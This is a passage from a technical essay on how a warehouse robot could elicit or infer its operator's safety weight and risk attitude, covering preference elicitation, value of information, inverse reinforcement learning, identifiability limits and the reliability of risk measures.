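| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 3% | 11% |
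| 9–10 | above 1.37 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

In Holt and Laury's experiment, about two thirds of the volunteers made more than four safe choices even when only a few dollars were at stake. Imaginary prizes twenty times as large made little difference, but the share was 81% when those larger prizes were real, compared with 56% when they were imaginary. The volunteers had some practice by then, but this is unlikely to explain the rise, because their choices with large real prizes also differed from their choices on a final list with small prizes. A robot that asks its operator to imagine a toppled stack is also using imaginary stakes, so it may well underestimate her risk aversion.

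Every question so far involves chance, which makes it hard to isolate the safety weight. The engineer can instead ask a trade-off question without risk, such as how much extra output would make up for an item that is certain to drop. An answer of 700 points fits Tong's values, and 910 fits a multiplier of 1.3. In practice the engineer would ask for the answer in minutes or parcels rather than points, and would need to know how she values those.

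The next table gives the answers of all three operators and of someone who decides by averages. Its second row is a paired list for the warehouse, in which the operator compares a normal pick with the fast grasp at a series of probabilities that the rack is hazardous.

| Question | Plain average | Harm-weigher | Exponential | Tail-watcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean pick (otherwise a toppled stack) that equals a sure normal pick | 66.7% | 72.2% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
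| Highest chance of a hazardous rack at which she allows the grasp | 33.9% | 28.3% | 29.2% | 29.7% |
| Sure value that equals a coin flip between 0 and +500 | 250 | 250 | 241 | 235 |
| Output that makes up for a certain dropped item | 700 | 910 | 700 | 700 |

The standard gamble barely distinguishes the three operators, since their answers lie within 1.5 percentage points of each other. If the list moves in steps of five points, it does not distinguish them at all, because all three refuse at 30% and accept at 25%. Both questions mix harm with chance, just as the fast grasp does.

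### Two questions that separate the three operators

A better approach is to look for offers on which the three disagree. Suppose a retrieval is certain to save output worth 800 points and to do damage worth −700. The harm-weigher values this at 800 − 1.3 × 700 = −110 and refuses. The other two see a sure gain of 100 and accept. Any output between 700 and 910 would separate the harm-weigher from the other two, and 800 is close to the middle, which leaves a margin for careless answers on either side.

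The remaining pair differ in how they respond to the size of the stakes. Divide every value in the fast grasp by ten, so that a toppled stack costs 100 and a clean fast pick gains 50, and leave the chances alone. The harm-weigher's total shrinks from −26.6 to −2.7 and the tail-watcher's from −4.3 to −0.4, so both still refuse. For the exponential operator, acceptance requires that

0.21e^(0.03) + 0.06e^(0.021) + 0.065 + 0.105e^(−0.006) + 0.56e^(−0.015) < 1.

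The left side is 0.9987, which gives a certainty equivalent of −ln(0.9987)/0.0003, or about +4.3, so she accepts. Her utility curve is almost straight over stakes this small.

Two yes-or-no answers therefore identify the operator, if she is one of the three types. None of the three would refuse the package and accept the shrunken gamble, but someone else might, such as an operator who multiplies harms by 1.16 and also has exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.0003. A robot that received this pair of answers would learn that its list of types was incomplete.

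The shrunken gamble has a practical weakness. The tail-watcher prefers refusing it by less than half a point, and nobody's preferences are that precise. Suppose an operator accepts an offer worth V to her with probability 1/(1 + e^(−V/50)), a common model of imperfect choice. She would then accept a sure gain of 100 about 88% of the time. The exponential operator would accept the shrunken gamble 52% of the time and the tail-watcher 50%, so the robot would need more than two thousand such answers to be 95% sure which operator it had.

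Larger stakes give a much clearer result. Consider a coin flip between −2,500 and +3,500:

| Offer | Harm-weigher | Exponential | Tail-watcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure +800 output, −700 damage | −110, refuses | +100, accepts | +100, accepts |
| Fast grasp at a tenth of the stakes | −2.7, refuses | +4.3, accepts | −0.4, refuses |
| Coin flip, −2,500 or +3,500 | +125, accepts | −700, refuses | +320, accepts |

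An outcome of −2,500 is worse than two toppled stacks, so no warehouse would let a robot stage that flip for real. The operator could only imagine it, and Holt and Laury found that people misjudge their own caution when large stakes are imagined. Their results still support varying the stakes. Volunteers became more cautious as real prizes grew, which the exponential formula predicts and a tail average over dollars does not.

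### How a system picks its next question

With dozens of hypotheses, an engineer can't find separating questions by hand. Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed in 2000 that a system should choose questions by their expected value of information. For each question, the system goes through every possible answer, updates its probabilities as if it had received that answer, and finds the action that would then be best. Averaging over the answers shows how well it would do after asking:

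value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best action given that answer) − (value of the best action now)

Suppose the robot considers the three operators equally likely and can carry out the sure package. Acting at once is worth (−110 + 100 + 100)/3 = +30 on average. If it asks first, it can drop the package when the operator is the harm-weigher, which raises the average to (0 + 100 + 100)/3, or about 66.7. Asking therefore adds about 36.7 points on average, before subtracting the burden of interrupting her.

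For the original fast grasp, the same question has no value, because all three operators refuse the grasp anyway. The answer would still cut the robot's uncertainty about the operator from 1.58 bits to 0.67 on average. A system that seeks information for its own sake can therefore use up an operator's patience on questions whose answers change no decision.

A system that looks only one question ahead can also stop asking too early. Suppose a proposal is worth +60 to the harm-weigher and the exponential operator and −50 to the tail-watcher. If the robot asks only about the package, it either identifies the harm-weigher or is left with an even chance of the other two, for whom the proposal averages +5. It proceeds in both cases, so the question has no value. Asking only about the shrunken gamble has no value for the same reason. But the two answers together identify the tail-watcher, so the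 robot can decline the proposal in that case, which raises the average from 23.3 to 40. In 2002, Craig Boutilier treated the whole conversation as a planning problem, in which a question's value depends partly on the later questions it makes useful.

These methods need probabilities for the different types, but minimax regret, which Kevin Regan and Boutilier applied to learning reward functions, needs only a range of possible reward functions. An action's regret is how much worse it is than the best action under the true reward function. The system takes the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, and looks for questions whose answers would reduce that maximum.

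Suppose the robot knows only that the operator's safety weight w lies between 1 and 2. The fast grasp is worth 301 − 252w, so proceeding could turn out 203 points worse than halting (if w is 2), and halting could turn out 49 points worse than proceeding (if w is 1). The robot therefore halts, with a worst-case regret of 49. The most useful question tests a weight near 1.19, where the decision changes. For example, the robot could ask whether the operator would accept a certain 700 points of damage in exchange for 840 points of output, which reveals whether w is above 1.2. If it is, halting is certainly right. If not, the robot can proceed with a worst-case regret of 1.4. Asking whether w is above 1.5 would split the range in half but be much less useful, because after a "no" the robot would still halt with a worst-case regret of 49.

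Methods that narrow a range in this way are fragile when people make mistakes. The *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026), which designs each comparison based on earlier answers, assumes that the person never makes a mistake and that the system always records her answers correctly. Suppose an operator with a weight of 1.25 accepts the 840-point offer by mistake. A robot that makes the same assumption would permanently rule out her true weight and run a retrieval that is worth −14 to her.

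Cheng and colleagues studied how to design questions for people who use spectral risk measures. Their learner starts with a finite list of candidates, each consisting of a cost function and a spectral measure, and assumes that the true pair is on the list. In each round, the learner sets the odds of every result under each available action, and the person picks the action she finds best. Their identification theorem states that for any two different candidates, there is some set of odds under which they lead to different choices. The theorem requires at least three results with different costs. If the only results were a toppled stack and a normal pick, every candidate would favor the action less likely to topple the stack, so the learner would learn nothing about her from her choices. The theorem also assumes that every candidate's costs are on a scale from 0 to 1 and that no candidate puts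 unlimited weight on the very worst cases.

For each candidate, their learner calculates how much worse the person's choice would be than her best option if that candidate were true. It adds up these regrets over the rounds and makes the candidate's probability proportional to e^(−k × total regret), so one surprising answer doesn't eliminate a candidate. A larger k makes the learner commit faster but increases the risk that it commits to the wrong candidate. Cheng and colleagues proved that the probability of the true candidate tends to one if questions are drawn at random, but in their simulations with 36 candidates, this took up to 5,000 rounds.

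The learner converged far faster with designed questions. It measures how well a question separates two candidates by multiplying their regrets, where each candidate's regret is what it would lose by taking the other's preferred action. The learner can compute this product for the two leading candidates or average it over all pairs. For the exponential operator and the tail-watcher, with each regret measured in certainty equivalents, the product is about 2 for the shrunken gamble and about 224,000 for the large coin flip. The theorem covers this pair too, because the exponential operator counts as a candidate whose cost function is curved and whose spectral measure is the plain average.

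Cheng and colleagues show that, when the costs are already known, a single choice from a menu of L gambles over 2L + 1 results can identify any one of L candidates. For 36 candidates, the menu would have 36 gambles over 73 results, which is too much for a floor operator to read in practice.

The simulated people in these experiments always chose correctly. When Cheng and colleagues tested one whose attitude was not on the list of candidates, the learner using designed questions converged confidently on the nearest candidate. A confident posterior is therefore not evidence that the list was adequate.

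### How far the answers can be trusted

These algorithms all assume that the person has a definite attitude to risk, which her answers reveal. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, tested something close to this assumption by giving 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking over a day. The measures included self-ratings, tasks such as choosing between lotteries, and records of how often people smoked, gambled or did other risky things.

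The self-ratings and the tasks had an average correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, so one measure accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in the other. The tasks correlated with one another at only 0.08, and the self-ratings at 0.20. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.5 as the minimum for two measures that are supposed to capture the same thing.

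In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) looked more closely at six tasks with real money, including Holt and Laury's list. The share of people classified as risk-seeking ranged from none, in a game of pumping up a virtual balloon, to 79% in a card game. Only 13% of people were classified the same way in all six tasks, roughly what chance would produce given the share of risk-seekers in each task. When the researchers fitted a version of prospect theory to each person's choices, the fitted numbers also changed from task to task. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct their risk preferences in the course of answering. If so, the answers a robot gets could depend as much on its questions as on the operator, even if the questions are perfectly designed.

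*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a larger body of evidence. It combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 people, and found an average correlation of 0.17 between measures. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, even though the tasks have an estimated reliability of only 0.25, against 0.61 for self-ratings. Whether two measures were of the same kind and concerned the same area of life mattered much more. This is evidence against learning an operator's attitude from harmless gambles over delays and applying it to accidents, as Dyer and Sarin's conjecture would allow. It doesn't refute the conjecture, because these measures mostly do not separate attitude to risk from strength of preference.

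What people say about themselves contains some stable signal. From the 39 measures, Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor of risk preference, which draws mainly on self-ratings and also relates to real activities such as smoking. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, which uses the same data, reports that the factor had a retest reliability of 0.85 over six months in a subgroup of 109 people. But producing this factor took a long battery of questions, which a warehouse operator will not sit through.

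Drawing on earlier work, Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán advise developers in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* not to rely on hypothetical lottery choices, which demand a lot of the user and predict real choices poorly. They prefer to start by asking users how willing they are to take risks, from 0 to 10. The answer places the user in one of five broad classes, and the assistant behaves differently for each. A travel assistant would get someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. The assistant can then adjust to the choices it observes in one area of the user's life without applying those adjustments to other areas.

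The case for the single question rests partly on a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, who found that such self-ratings predict behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. The correlation of 0.06 in Frey and colleagues' data suggests that self-ratings predict any one person's behaviour only weakly, although they may still be useful across a population. Using a coarse class at least avoids implying that the robot knows the overseer's attitude precisely.

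For the warehouse, though, the classes omit the distinction that matters. The harm-weigher, the exponential operator and the tail-watcher might all call themselves a 3. The robot would then be suitably cautious with the fast grasp but still not know whether to carry out the sure package. It could find out by asking a riskless trade-off question about dropped items. Such a question also fits two other recommendations in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, which are to ask about the domain where the AI will work and to keep questions close to the choices people actually face. Because the question involves no risk, the poor agreement among risk measures is not direct evidence against using it.

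### Language models as interviewers

People seldom state their preferences as indifference points, but a language model can work with what they do say. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) presents an interviewer for investors that combines a language model with an explicit posterior. The system keeps 200 weighted guesses about how much the client cares about each of several dimensions, such as risk tolerance or fees. Before each turn, it scores candidate questions by how much it expects each to reduce its uncertainty about the client's ranking of the available portfolios. The language model then words the highest-scoring question. When the client answers in free text, the model rates what the answer implies for each dimension, and the system converts those ratings into evidence. The client can also state hard rules, which exclude a portfolio regardless of its other merits. An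 operator could use such a rule to forbid any retrieval from a damaged rack.

If the AI scores questions by how much they would reveal about the overseer's ranking of portfolios, it treats two guesses about the overseer's attitudes as the same when they rank every portfolio alike. This avoids some of the questions it would waste by trying to learn everything about those attitudes. But a question can still score well if it only settles which portfolio ranks sixtieth.

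Tiwari and colleagues tested the system on five invented investors, played by another language model, with 75 portfolios to choose from and 50 simulated conversations for each investor. After one turn, the mean regret (the gap in value between the recommended portfolio and the best one) was 0.278, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier systems, OPEN and PEBOL. After five turns it was 0.038, over 90% below both. Much of the early advantage came from survey data about real investors, which gave the system sensible initial guesses. The advantage was smaller against language models that held the conversation themselves. The system reached its lowest regret sooner than they did for two of the five investors and was competitive for the others.

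Asking more questions did not always help. For two of the investors, regret fell quickly and then fluctuated, while a simpler version that asked only for pairwise comparisons ended with lower regret. Tiwari and colleagues think that late questions of an unfamiliar type worsened estimates that were already good. The same could happen to a robot that keeps asking its operator questions after it has learned enough to act.

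These are good results for a simulation, but the test favored the system. Each simulated investor had stable preferences, which real people may lack, and a hidden utility function that was a weighted sum, the same form the system assumes. The system also treats risk tolerance as a preference for low-volatility portfolios, with its own weight in the sum. That may be enough for ranking portfolios, but it gives a robot little guidance on which accident risks an operator would accept.

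Nobody knows a person's true utility function, so tests on people need a different measure of success. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gives each participant ten more random comparisons after the elicitation ends and counts how often the learned weights predict the answers, with some tolerance for near-ties. It also gives language models the participants' explanations of their choices, to test whether a predictor that isn't limited to a weighted sum does better. A warehouse robot could similarly save a few questions about racks for testing. If the hypothesis it considered most probable failed to predict the operator's answers, the robot would have reason to distrust its list of operator types, even if it had assigned that hypothesis a very high probability.

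## Learning the overseer's attitudes from choices and vetoes

A floor operator lets some retrievals go ahead and halts others throughout her shift, so the robot gathers evidence about her without taking up her time with questions. Her decisions also have real consequences, whereas her answers about toppled stacks concern imagined ones. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's reward function from behaviour of this kind, by looking for one that would explain it. It is called inverse because in ordinary reinforcement learning an engineer supplies the reward function and the machine looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible.

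Economists have studied a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

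A robot can copy the operator without learning her reward function, halting wherever she would have halted, but only in situations like those in its log. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that economists could not tell directly from past sales what a lower tax would do. They first had to infer what car buyers wanted, and could then estimate that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and cut emissions. A warehouse robot with a new gripper has a similar problem, because its log contains no decisions about what the gripper makes possible.

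### Many reward functions for the same behaviour

Behaviour never determines a reward function exactly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) starts from this limit. Suppose the operator halts every fast grasp at racks with a 30% chance of being hazardous. This is consistent with Tong's values with harms multiplied by 1.3 or more. It is also consistent with a reward function that gives every result zero, since she then loses nothing whatever she does. In tasks with several steps, behaviour also doesn't determine the timing of the reward. A reward of 500 points for delivering an item leads to the same behaviour as 250 for lifting it and 250 for delivering it, provided the robot delivers everything it lifts.

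Inconsistent choices narrow the range of possible values more than consistent ones do. In the earlier model of imperfect choice, the operator allows a proposal worth V to her with probability 1/(1 + e^(−V/σ)), where σ measures how erratic she is. If she allows 40% of a set of identical grasps, then V/σ = ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. With σ at 50, the grasp is worth about −20 to her. A perfectly consistent operator would veto every one of these grasps, and the robot would learn only that V is negative. But the robot needs a separate source for σ, because with σ at 10 the same choices would put V at about −4.

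Researchers also disagree about what causes the wavering. Economists usually attribute it to factors that the person sees but the observer doesn't, while machine-learning researchers often model it as randomness in the person's own policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that standard versions of the two accounts imply exactly the same data. The difference still affects how a robot should interpret a veto. If the operator halted one of two apparently identical retrievals because a colleague was standing near the aisle, the robot should not dismiss her veto as a slip.

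Extra assumptions can remove some of the ambiguity. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that choice frequencies determine the rewards if the analyst already knows the distribution of the noise, how much the person discounts the future, and the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. Halting, which is worth zero in Tong's model, could serve as the anchor. Even then, the robot would learn only the total value of the fast grasp to the operator, not how much of it comes from the toppled stack, the dropped item or her attitude to risk.

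### What a veto threshold reveals

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies people who choose between two options without being sure which is right. In the main example, an emergency-room doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can err by treating someone who is not having one or by failing to treat someone who is.

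The operator can make two similar errors. If she halts the robot at a sound rack, she gives up a gain F, and if she lets it proceed at a hazardous one, she suffers a loss H. When the chance of a hazard is q, halting costs her (1 − q)F on average and proceeding costs her qH. She therefore halts when

q ≥ F / (F + H).

With Tong's values, F is 430 and H is 840, so she halts at 33.9% or above. Doubling both numbers would leave this threshold unchanged, so we can infer only the ratio H/F from it, here 1.95. Laidlaw and Russell prove the general version: when each of the four combinations of decision and truth has its own loss, the four losses reduce to a single parameter.

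The robot estimates the threshold from the highest chance of a hazard at which the operator let a grasp go ahead and the lowest at which she halted one, since the threshold lies between them. To estimate it to within ε, the robot needs to see a decision within ε of it on each side. If p_c is the density of cases near the threshold, a decision falls within ε on a given side with probability p_c ε, so the robot can expect to see one about every 1/(p_c ε) decisions. ln(2/δ)/(p_c ε) decisions are enough for a confidence of 1 − δ, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method needs fewer by more than a constant factor.

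If the racks' hazard chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, p_c is 1, and the robot needs 185 decisions to find the threshold to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. A real warehouse probably has few racks near the threshold. If they are a tenth as common, the robot needs about 1,850 decisions. The thresholds of the exponential operator and the tail-watcher are only half a percentage point apart, so telling them apart would take about 1,500 decisions even with an even spread, and the robot would have to know in advance that the operator was one of the two.

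If every rack is plainly sound or plainly failing, p_c is zero and no number of decisions is enough. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, so an observer can't learn from the decision how a person weighs freedom of movement against public health. The observer can learn this from decisions about a traveller who has some symptoms and no test result.

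Riskless trade-off questions can still measure a safety weight. Laidlaw and Russell assume that each case has a correct decision that everyone would agree on if they knew the facts. But people can know all the facts about a retrieval that is certain to gain 800 points and do 700 points of damage, and still disagree about whether to run it, so the choice is informative even without uncertainty.

The robot's estimate also depends on how much of her information the operator uses. Laidlaw and Russell consider a hurried doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but decides as well as possible from those two readings. If the observer knows which readings the doctor uses, learning the threshold takes about as many decisions as before. If the observer has to learn that too, Laidlaw and Russell's bound on the number of decisions grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof needs a further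 technical condition. Similarly, if an operator ignores the robot's force sensors, the robot has to discover this before it can interpret her vetoes.

### Why one threshold cannot separate safety weight from risk aversion

The ratio H/F combines how bad the operator finds harm with how she feels about risk. To see this, take a simpler grasp with only two possible results, a clean pick worth +500 and a toppled stack worth −1000. Give her a safety weight w and a utility function u, with u(0) = 0. She is indifferent between this grasp and halting when the chance of a toppled stack, p, satisfies

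(1 − p) × u(500) + p × u(−1000w) = 0,

which rearranges to

(1 − p)/p = −u(−1000w) / u(500).

The vetoes supply the left-hand side, which is a single number. The right-hand side has two unknowns, the weight w and the shape of u. For any reasonable w, the robot can find a curve u that makes the two sides equal. If the robot also allows for operators who weight probabilities, there are even more possibilities.

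All five operators in the next table accept the grasp if the chance of toppling the stack is at most 27.8%, and halt it otherwise. The last two columns show how they differ in other situations.

| Safety weight | Attitude to risk | Threshold for this grasp | Threshold at a tenth of the stakes | Sure value that equals a coin flip between 0 and +500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Neutral | 27.8% | 27.8% | 250 |
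| 1.15 | Exponential utility, a = 0.000147 | 27.8% | 30.1% | 245 |
| 1 | Exponential utility, a = 0.000345 | 27.8% | 32.8% | 239 |
| 1 | Buchak's r(P) = P^1.246 | 27.8% | 27.8% | 211 |
| 1.5 | Likes risk, a = −0.000145 | 27.8% | 25.3% | 254 |

More vetoes of the same grasp would make the 27.8% figure more precise but would never distinguish between the rows. Tong's original grasp has the same limitation, even though it has five possible results, because only the chance of a hazard changes from one rack to the next. For an operator who maximises expected utility, the grasp therefore in effect has only two results, a sound rack and a hazardous one.

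The robot can tell most of these operators apart if its log includes retrievals with different stakes. But the risk-neutral operator with a weight of 1.3 and the one with Buchak's risk function still have the same threshold at a tenth of the stakes. To distinguish these two, the robot needs choices that involve only gains or choices without risk, and an ordinary shift may contain few of either.

### Inferring attitude to risk from driving and stacking cups

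Researchers usually infer attitudes to risk from richer behaviour than a single veto. Singh and colleagues put ten people in a driving simulator and asked them to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead had a 30% chance each of carrying on as before, accelerating or braking, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. After a minute of practice, each person drove for a minute to train the model and another to test it.

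The model describes a driver by weights on costs, such as being too close or too far behind, and by a coherent risk measure, expressed as a set of probability estimates. In the basic version of the method, the analyst knows the costs and starts by allowing every possible set of estimates. Each observed action then rules out some of them. Singh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process eventually predicts the driver's actions exactly.

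When the costs are unknown too, behaviour constrains only the products of cost weights and probability estimates. Singh and colleagues separate these factors by using the fact that the weights and the probabilities each sum to one. Adding up the products for one kind of cost gives its weight, and adding up those for one manoeuvre gives its probability. The results are exact only if the algorithm has recovered the products exactly. For the driving data, Singh and colleagues used a statistical fit, which doesn't guarantee exact recovery.

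The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the car ahead better than a risk-neutral one for all ten drivers, by 2.6% to 22%, with an average of about 11%. The largest gain was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths behind. Both models gave this driver similar cost weights, which suggests that adjusting the weights could not reproduce the effect of the driver's attitude to risk. The smallest gain was for a driver who followed much more closely and seemed risk-neutral. The sample is small, but the test is fair because it used a minute of driving held out from training.

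Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) studied simpler choices in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, starting with an online survey of 30 people. Each person imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Stopping meant a late fee, while accelerating risked a $500 ticket if the light turned red. Stopping was better on average when the light turned red 95% of the time, but accelerating was better when it turned red only 5% of the time. Most people still stopped in the 5% case.

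Kwon and colleagues compared two models of these drivers, a "noisily rational" model and a version of prospect theory. In the noisily rational model, people usually choose the option with the higher average but sometimes choose the other by mistake. The two models fitted about equally well at 95%, but prospect theory fitted far better at 5%. A noisily rational person at worst chooses at random, so the option with the lower average can never be the more popular one in that model.

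In their other experiments, a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower never fell and earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 points if it stayed up but fell 80% of the time. In preliminary studies, people chose the stable tower 84% of the time, according to the Stanford AI Lab. Kwon and colleagues call this choice suboptimal, which assumes that people should maximize their average score. If this was a mistake, it lost people only one point on average, since the unstable tower averages 0.20 × 105 = 21 points.

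The choice of tower also gives a single ratio that has several explanations. Prospect theory explains it by how people treat risk. But people may simply have disliked seeing a tower collapse, perhaps because they had to pick up the cups. If a collapse felt as bad as losing 1.25 points, the unstable tower would be worth 21 − 0.80 × 1.25 = 20 points, the same as the stable one, and any stronger dislike would favour the stable tower. A very small safety weight therefore explains the preference as well as risk aversion does.

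The better fit of prospect theory is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Kwon and colleagues tested both models on the same choices they had used to fit them, and prospect theory has several more adjustable numbers. A laboratory study with ten people is better evidence that the model is useful. Each participant practised ten times and then built one tower with each version of the robot. The noisily rational robot predicted that people would build the unstable tower and often reached for the cup they wanted. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. So a robot can benefit from predicting cautious choices without modelling why people make them, but it needs the reason once it has to act on someone's behalf in a new situation.

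### Learning a utility function when the reward is known

Lazzati and Metelli try to recover at least part of the reason. Because their model separates the reward function from the utility function, they can distinguish three problems: learning the utility when the reward is known, learning the reward when the utility is known, and learning both. They solve the first and leave the third, which they consider the most interesting and challenging, for later work.

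Even when the reward is known, a person's behaviour in one environment fits many utility functions. For example, the exponential operator's veto of the fast grasp at a 30% chance of a hazard fits a coefficient of either 0.0003 or 0.0006. But at a 27% chance, an operator with the lower coefficient would allow the grasp and one with the higher coefficient would halt it. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can both explain everything a person did in one environment, yet have no optimal course of action in common once the odds or the rewards change. A robot that picked one of them arbitrarily could also fail badly at imitating the person, or misjudge how much the person would value another plan.

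Observing the person in varied environments can solve the problem. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility function is unique if the observer knows the person's optimal behaviour for every possible set of odds and rewards, provided that the task has at least three states, two actions and two steps. The standard gamble shows why. If the environments include every gamble between the best and worst totals, the person's behaviour reveals which gamble they consider as good as each total in between. No warehouse supplies every possible environment, so in practice each new kind of retrieval can only shrink the set of utility functions that fit. One of Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms tests whether a proposed utility function fits the behaviour in all the environments observed so far, and another finds one that nearly fits.

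To test whether people behave as the model allows, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a small five-step task with monetary rewards. Ten of them chose differently depending on how much they had already earned. Most earlier methods can't account for this because they assume that a person's choice depends only on the current situation. A survey of 15 colleagues about hypothetical choices is weak evidence about people in general, but it suggests that a robot should record what happened earlier in the shift alongside each veto. Otherwise, an operator who takes more risks after a productive morning would look erratic.

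### Fear of harm or a wrong estimate

So far, the robot has known what the operator believes about the rack. In practice it may know only its own estimate, and she may have halted the grasp because she thinks the bracket is more likely to fail. For an operator who goes by averages and multiplies harms by w, the fast grasp at a hazard chance of p is worth

430 × (1 − p) − 840 × w × p,

so she halts it when w × p/(1 − p) is greater than 430/840, or 0.51. The safety weight and the odds of a hazard enter only as a product. An operator with a weight of 1.3 and accurate beliefs therefore halts exactly the same grasps as one with a weight of 1 who always overestimates the odds by a factor of 1.3. When the true chance is 30%, the latter believes it is 35.8%. No log of fast grasps would let the robot tell the two apart, however long it was.

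If the robot confuses the two, it will make mistakes in other decisions. If it mistakes the operator's overestimate for a high safety weight, it will refuse to run a retrieval that is certain to gain 800 points and do 700 points of damage, although she would welcome it. If it mistakes a high safety weight for an overestimate, it will expect accurate sensor readings to change her mind when they won't.

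The experiments contain the same ambiguity. Singh and colleagues did not tell drivers how often the car ahead would brake. The model for the most cautious driver gave braking a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, although the true figure was 0.3. This may reflect an attitude to risk, a mistaken belief or both, since the model represents all of these in the same way. The model that Kwon and colleagues fitted to their drivers also exaggerates both the chance of a red light and the loss from running one. In one version of their survey, however, they told people the chance was 5%, and they report that most people stopped in every situation tested. A mistaken belief is a less likely explanation there, unless people did not believe the number.

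The problem is worse if the observer also allows for irrationality, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into actions. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can choose any planner. The operator's vetoes might come from someone who dislikes toppled stacks and chooses well, or equally from someone who loves toppled stacks and always chooses the worst option, or from someone who wants nothing and halts the robot out of habit.

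A preference for simplicity isn't enough to rule out the strange explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic account of a person is longer because it has to describe their biases as well as their wishes. The observer therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and behaviour alone cannot supply these. One example is the assumption that a hurried doctor makes the best possible use of two readings. Such assumptions may be quite safe, as when a warehouse robot assumes that its operator does not want to be crushed.

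Rawat and Rust describe the aim of their field as recovering a person's rewards, beliefs and patience from behaviour. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which is called rational expectations. The analyst can then estimate beliefs from what actually happens and use choices to learn rewards and patience. The assumption is plausible for someone who has watched the same racks for years, but much less so for a new operator or for a rare event that nobody in the building has seen.

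A new operator also changes her behaviour as she learns, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how much an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. They first assume only that the learner's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then find the best action almost as well as the learner does by copying the learner's latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much better that action is, because a learner who quickly settles on it behaves the same whether it is better by one point or by a hundred. An observer can infer more if the learner keeps making mistakes in a known pattern, with larger mistakes less common than smaller ones. The observer can then work out the size of the rewards from how often the learner takes each action, after fixing the rewards' overall level.

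In the experienced operator's case, the most direct remedy is for the robot to give her new information and see whether her decisions change. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that she overestimates the hazard and that she has a high safety weight. It shows her an inspection report that puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, and she still halts the grasp. If she would halt it 90% of the time with a high safety weight, but only 20% of the time if she had been overestimating the hazard, the probability of a high safety weight rises from 50% to 82%. For this calculation, the robot's hypotheses must include her beliefs about the rack as well as her reward function and attitude to risk. The robot must also consider whether she believed the report.

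## Whether the AI should adopt the overseer's attitude to risk

Suppose the robot has learned that it works for the tail-watcher, who would halt the fast grasp even though its average on her own scale is positive. More data about her won't be enough to determine what the robot should do, because it must also judge whether her caution is a mistake to plan around or part of what she wants.

### A mistake or a preference

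Engineers have mostly treated such caution as a mistake. Kwon and colleagues, for instance, called it suboptimal when people chose the stable tower of cups over one with a slightly higher average. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, traces this view to the standard practice of designing an AI to maximise the expected value of its objective. Such an AI is risk neutral, and Thoma points out that designers seldom acknowledge this as a choice.

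Some cautious choices are mistakes, because the person overestimates the chance of a collapse or is cautious in a way that defeats her own aims. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of someone saving for retirement who picks the safest option every time she invests. She will almost certainly end up with much less than a mixed portfolio would have earned. If she also wants to be sure of a decent retirement, her adviser has to decide whether to respect her caution about each investment or her caution about her retirement as a whole.

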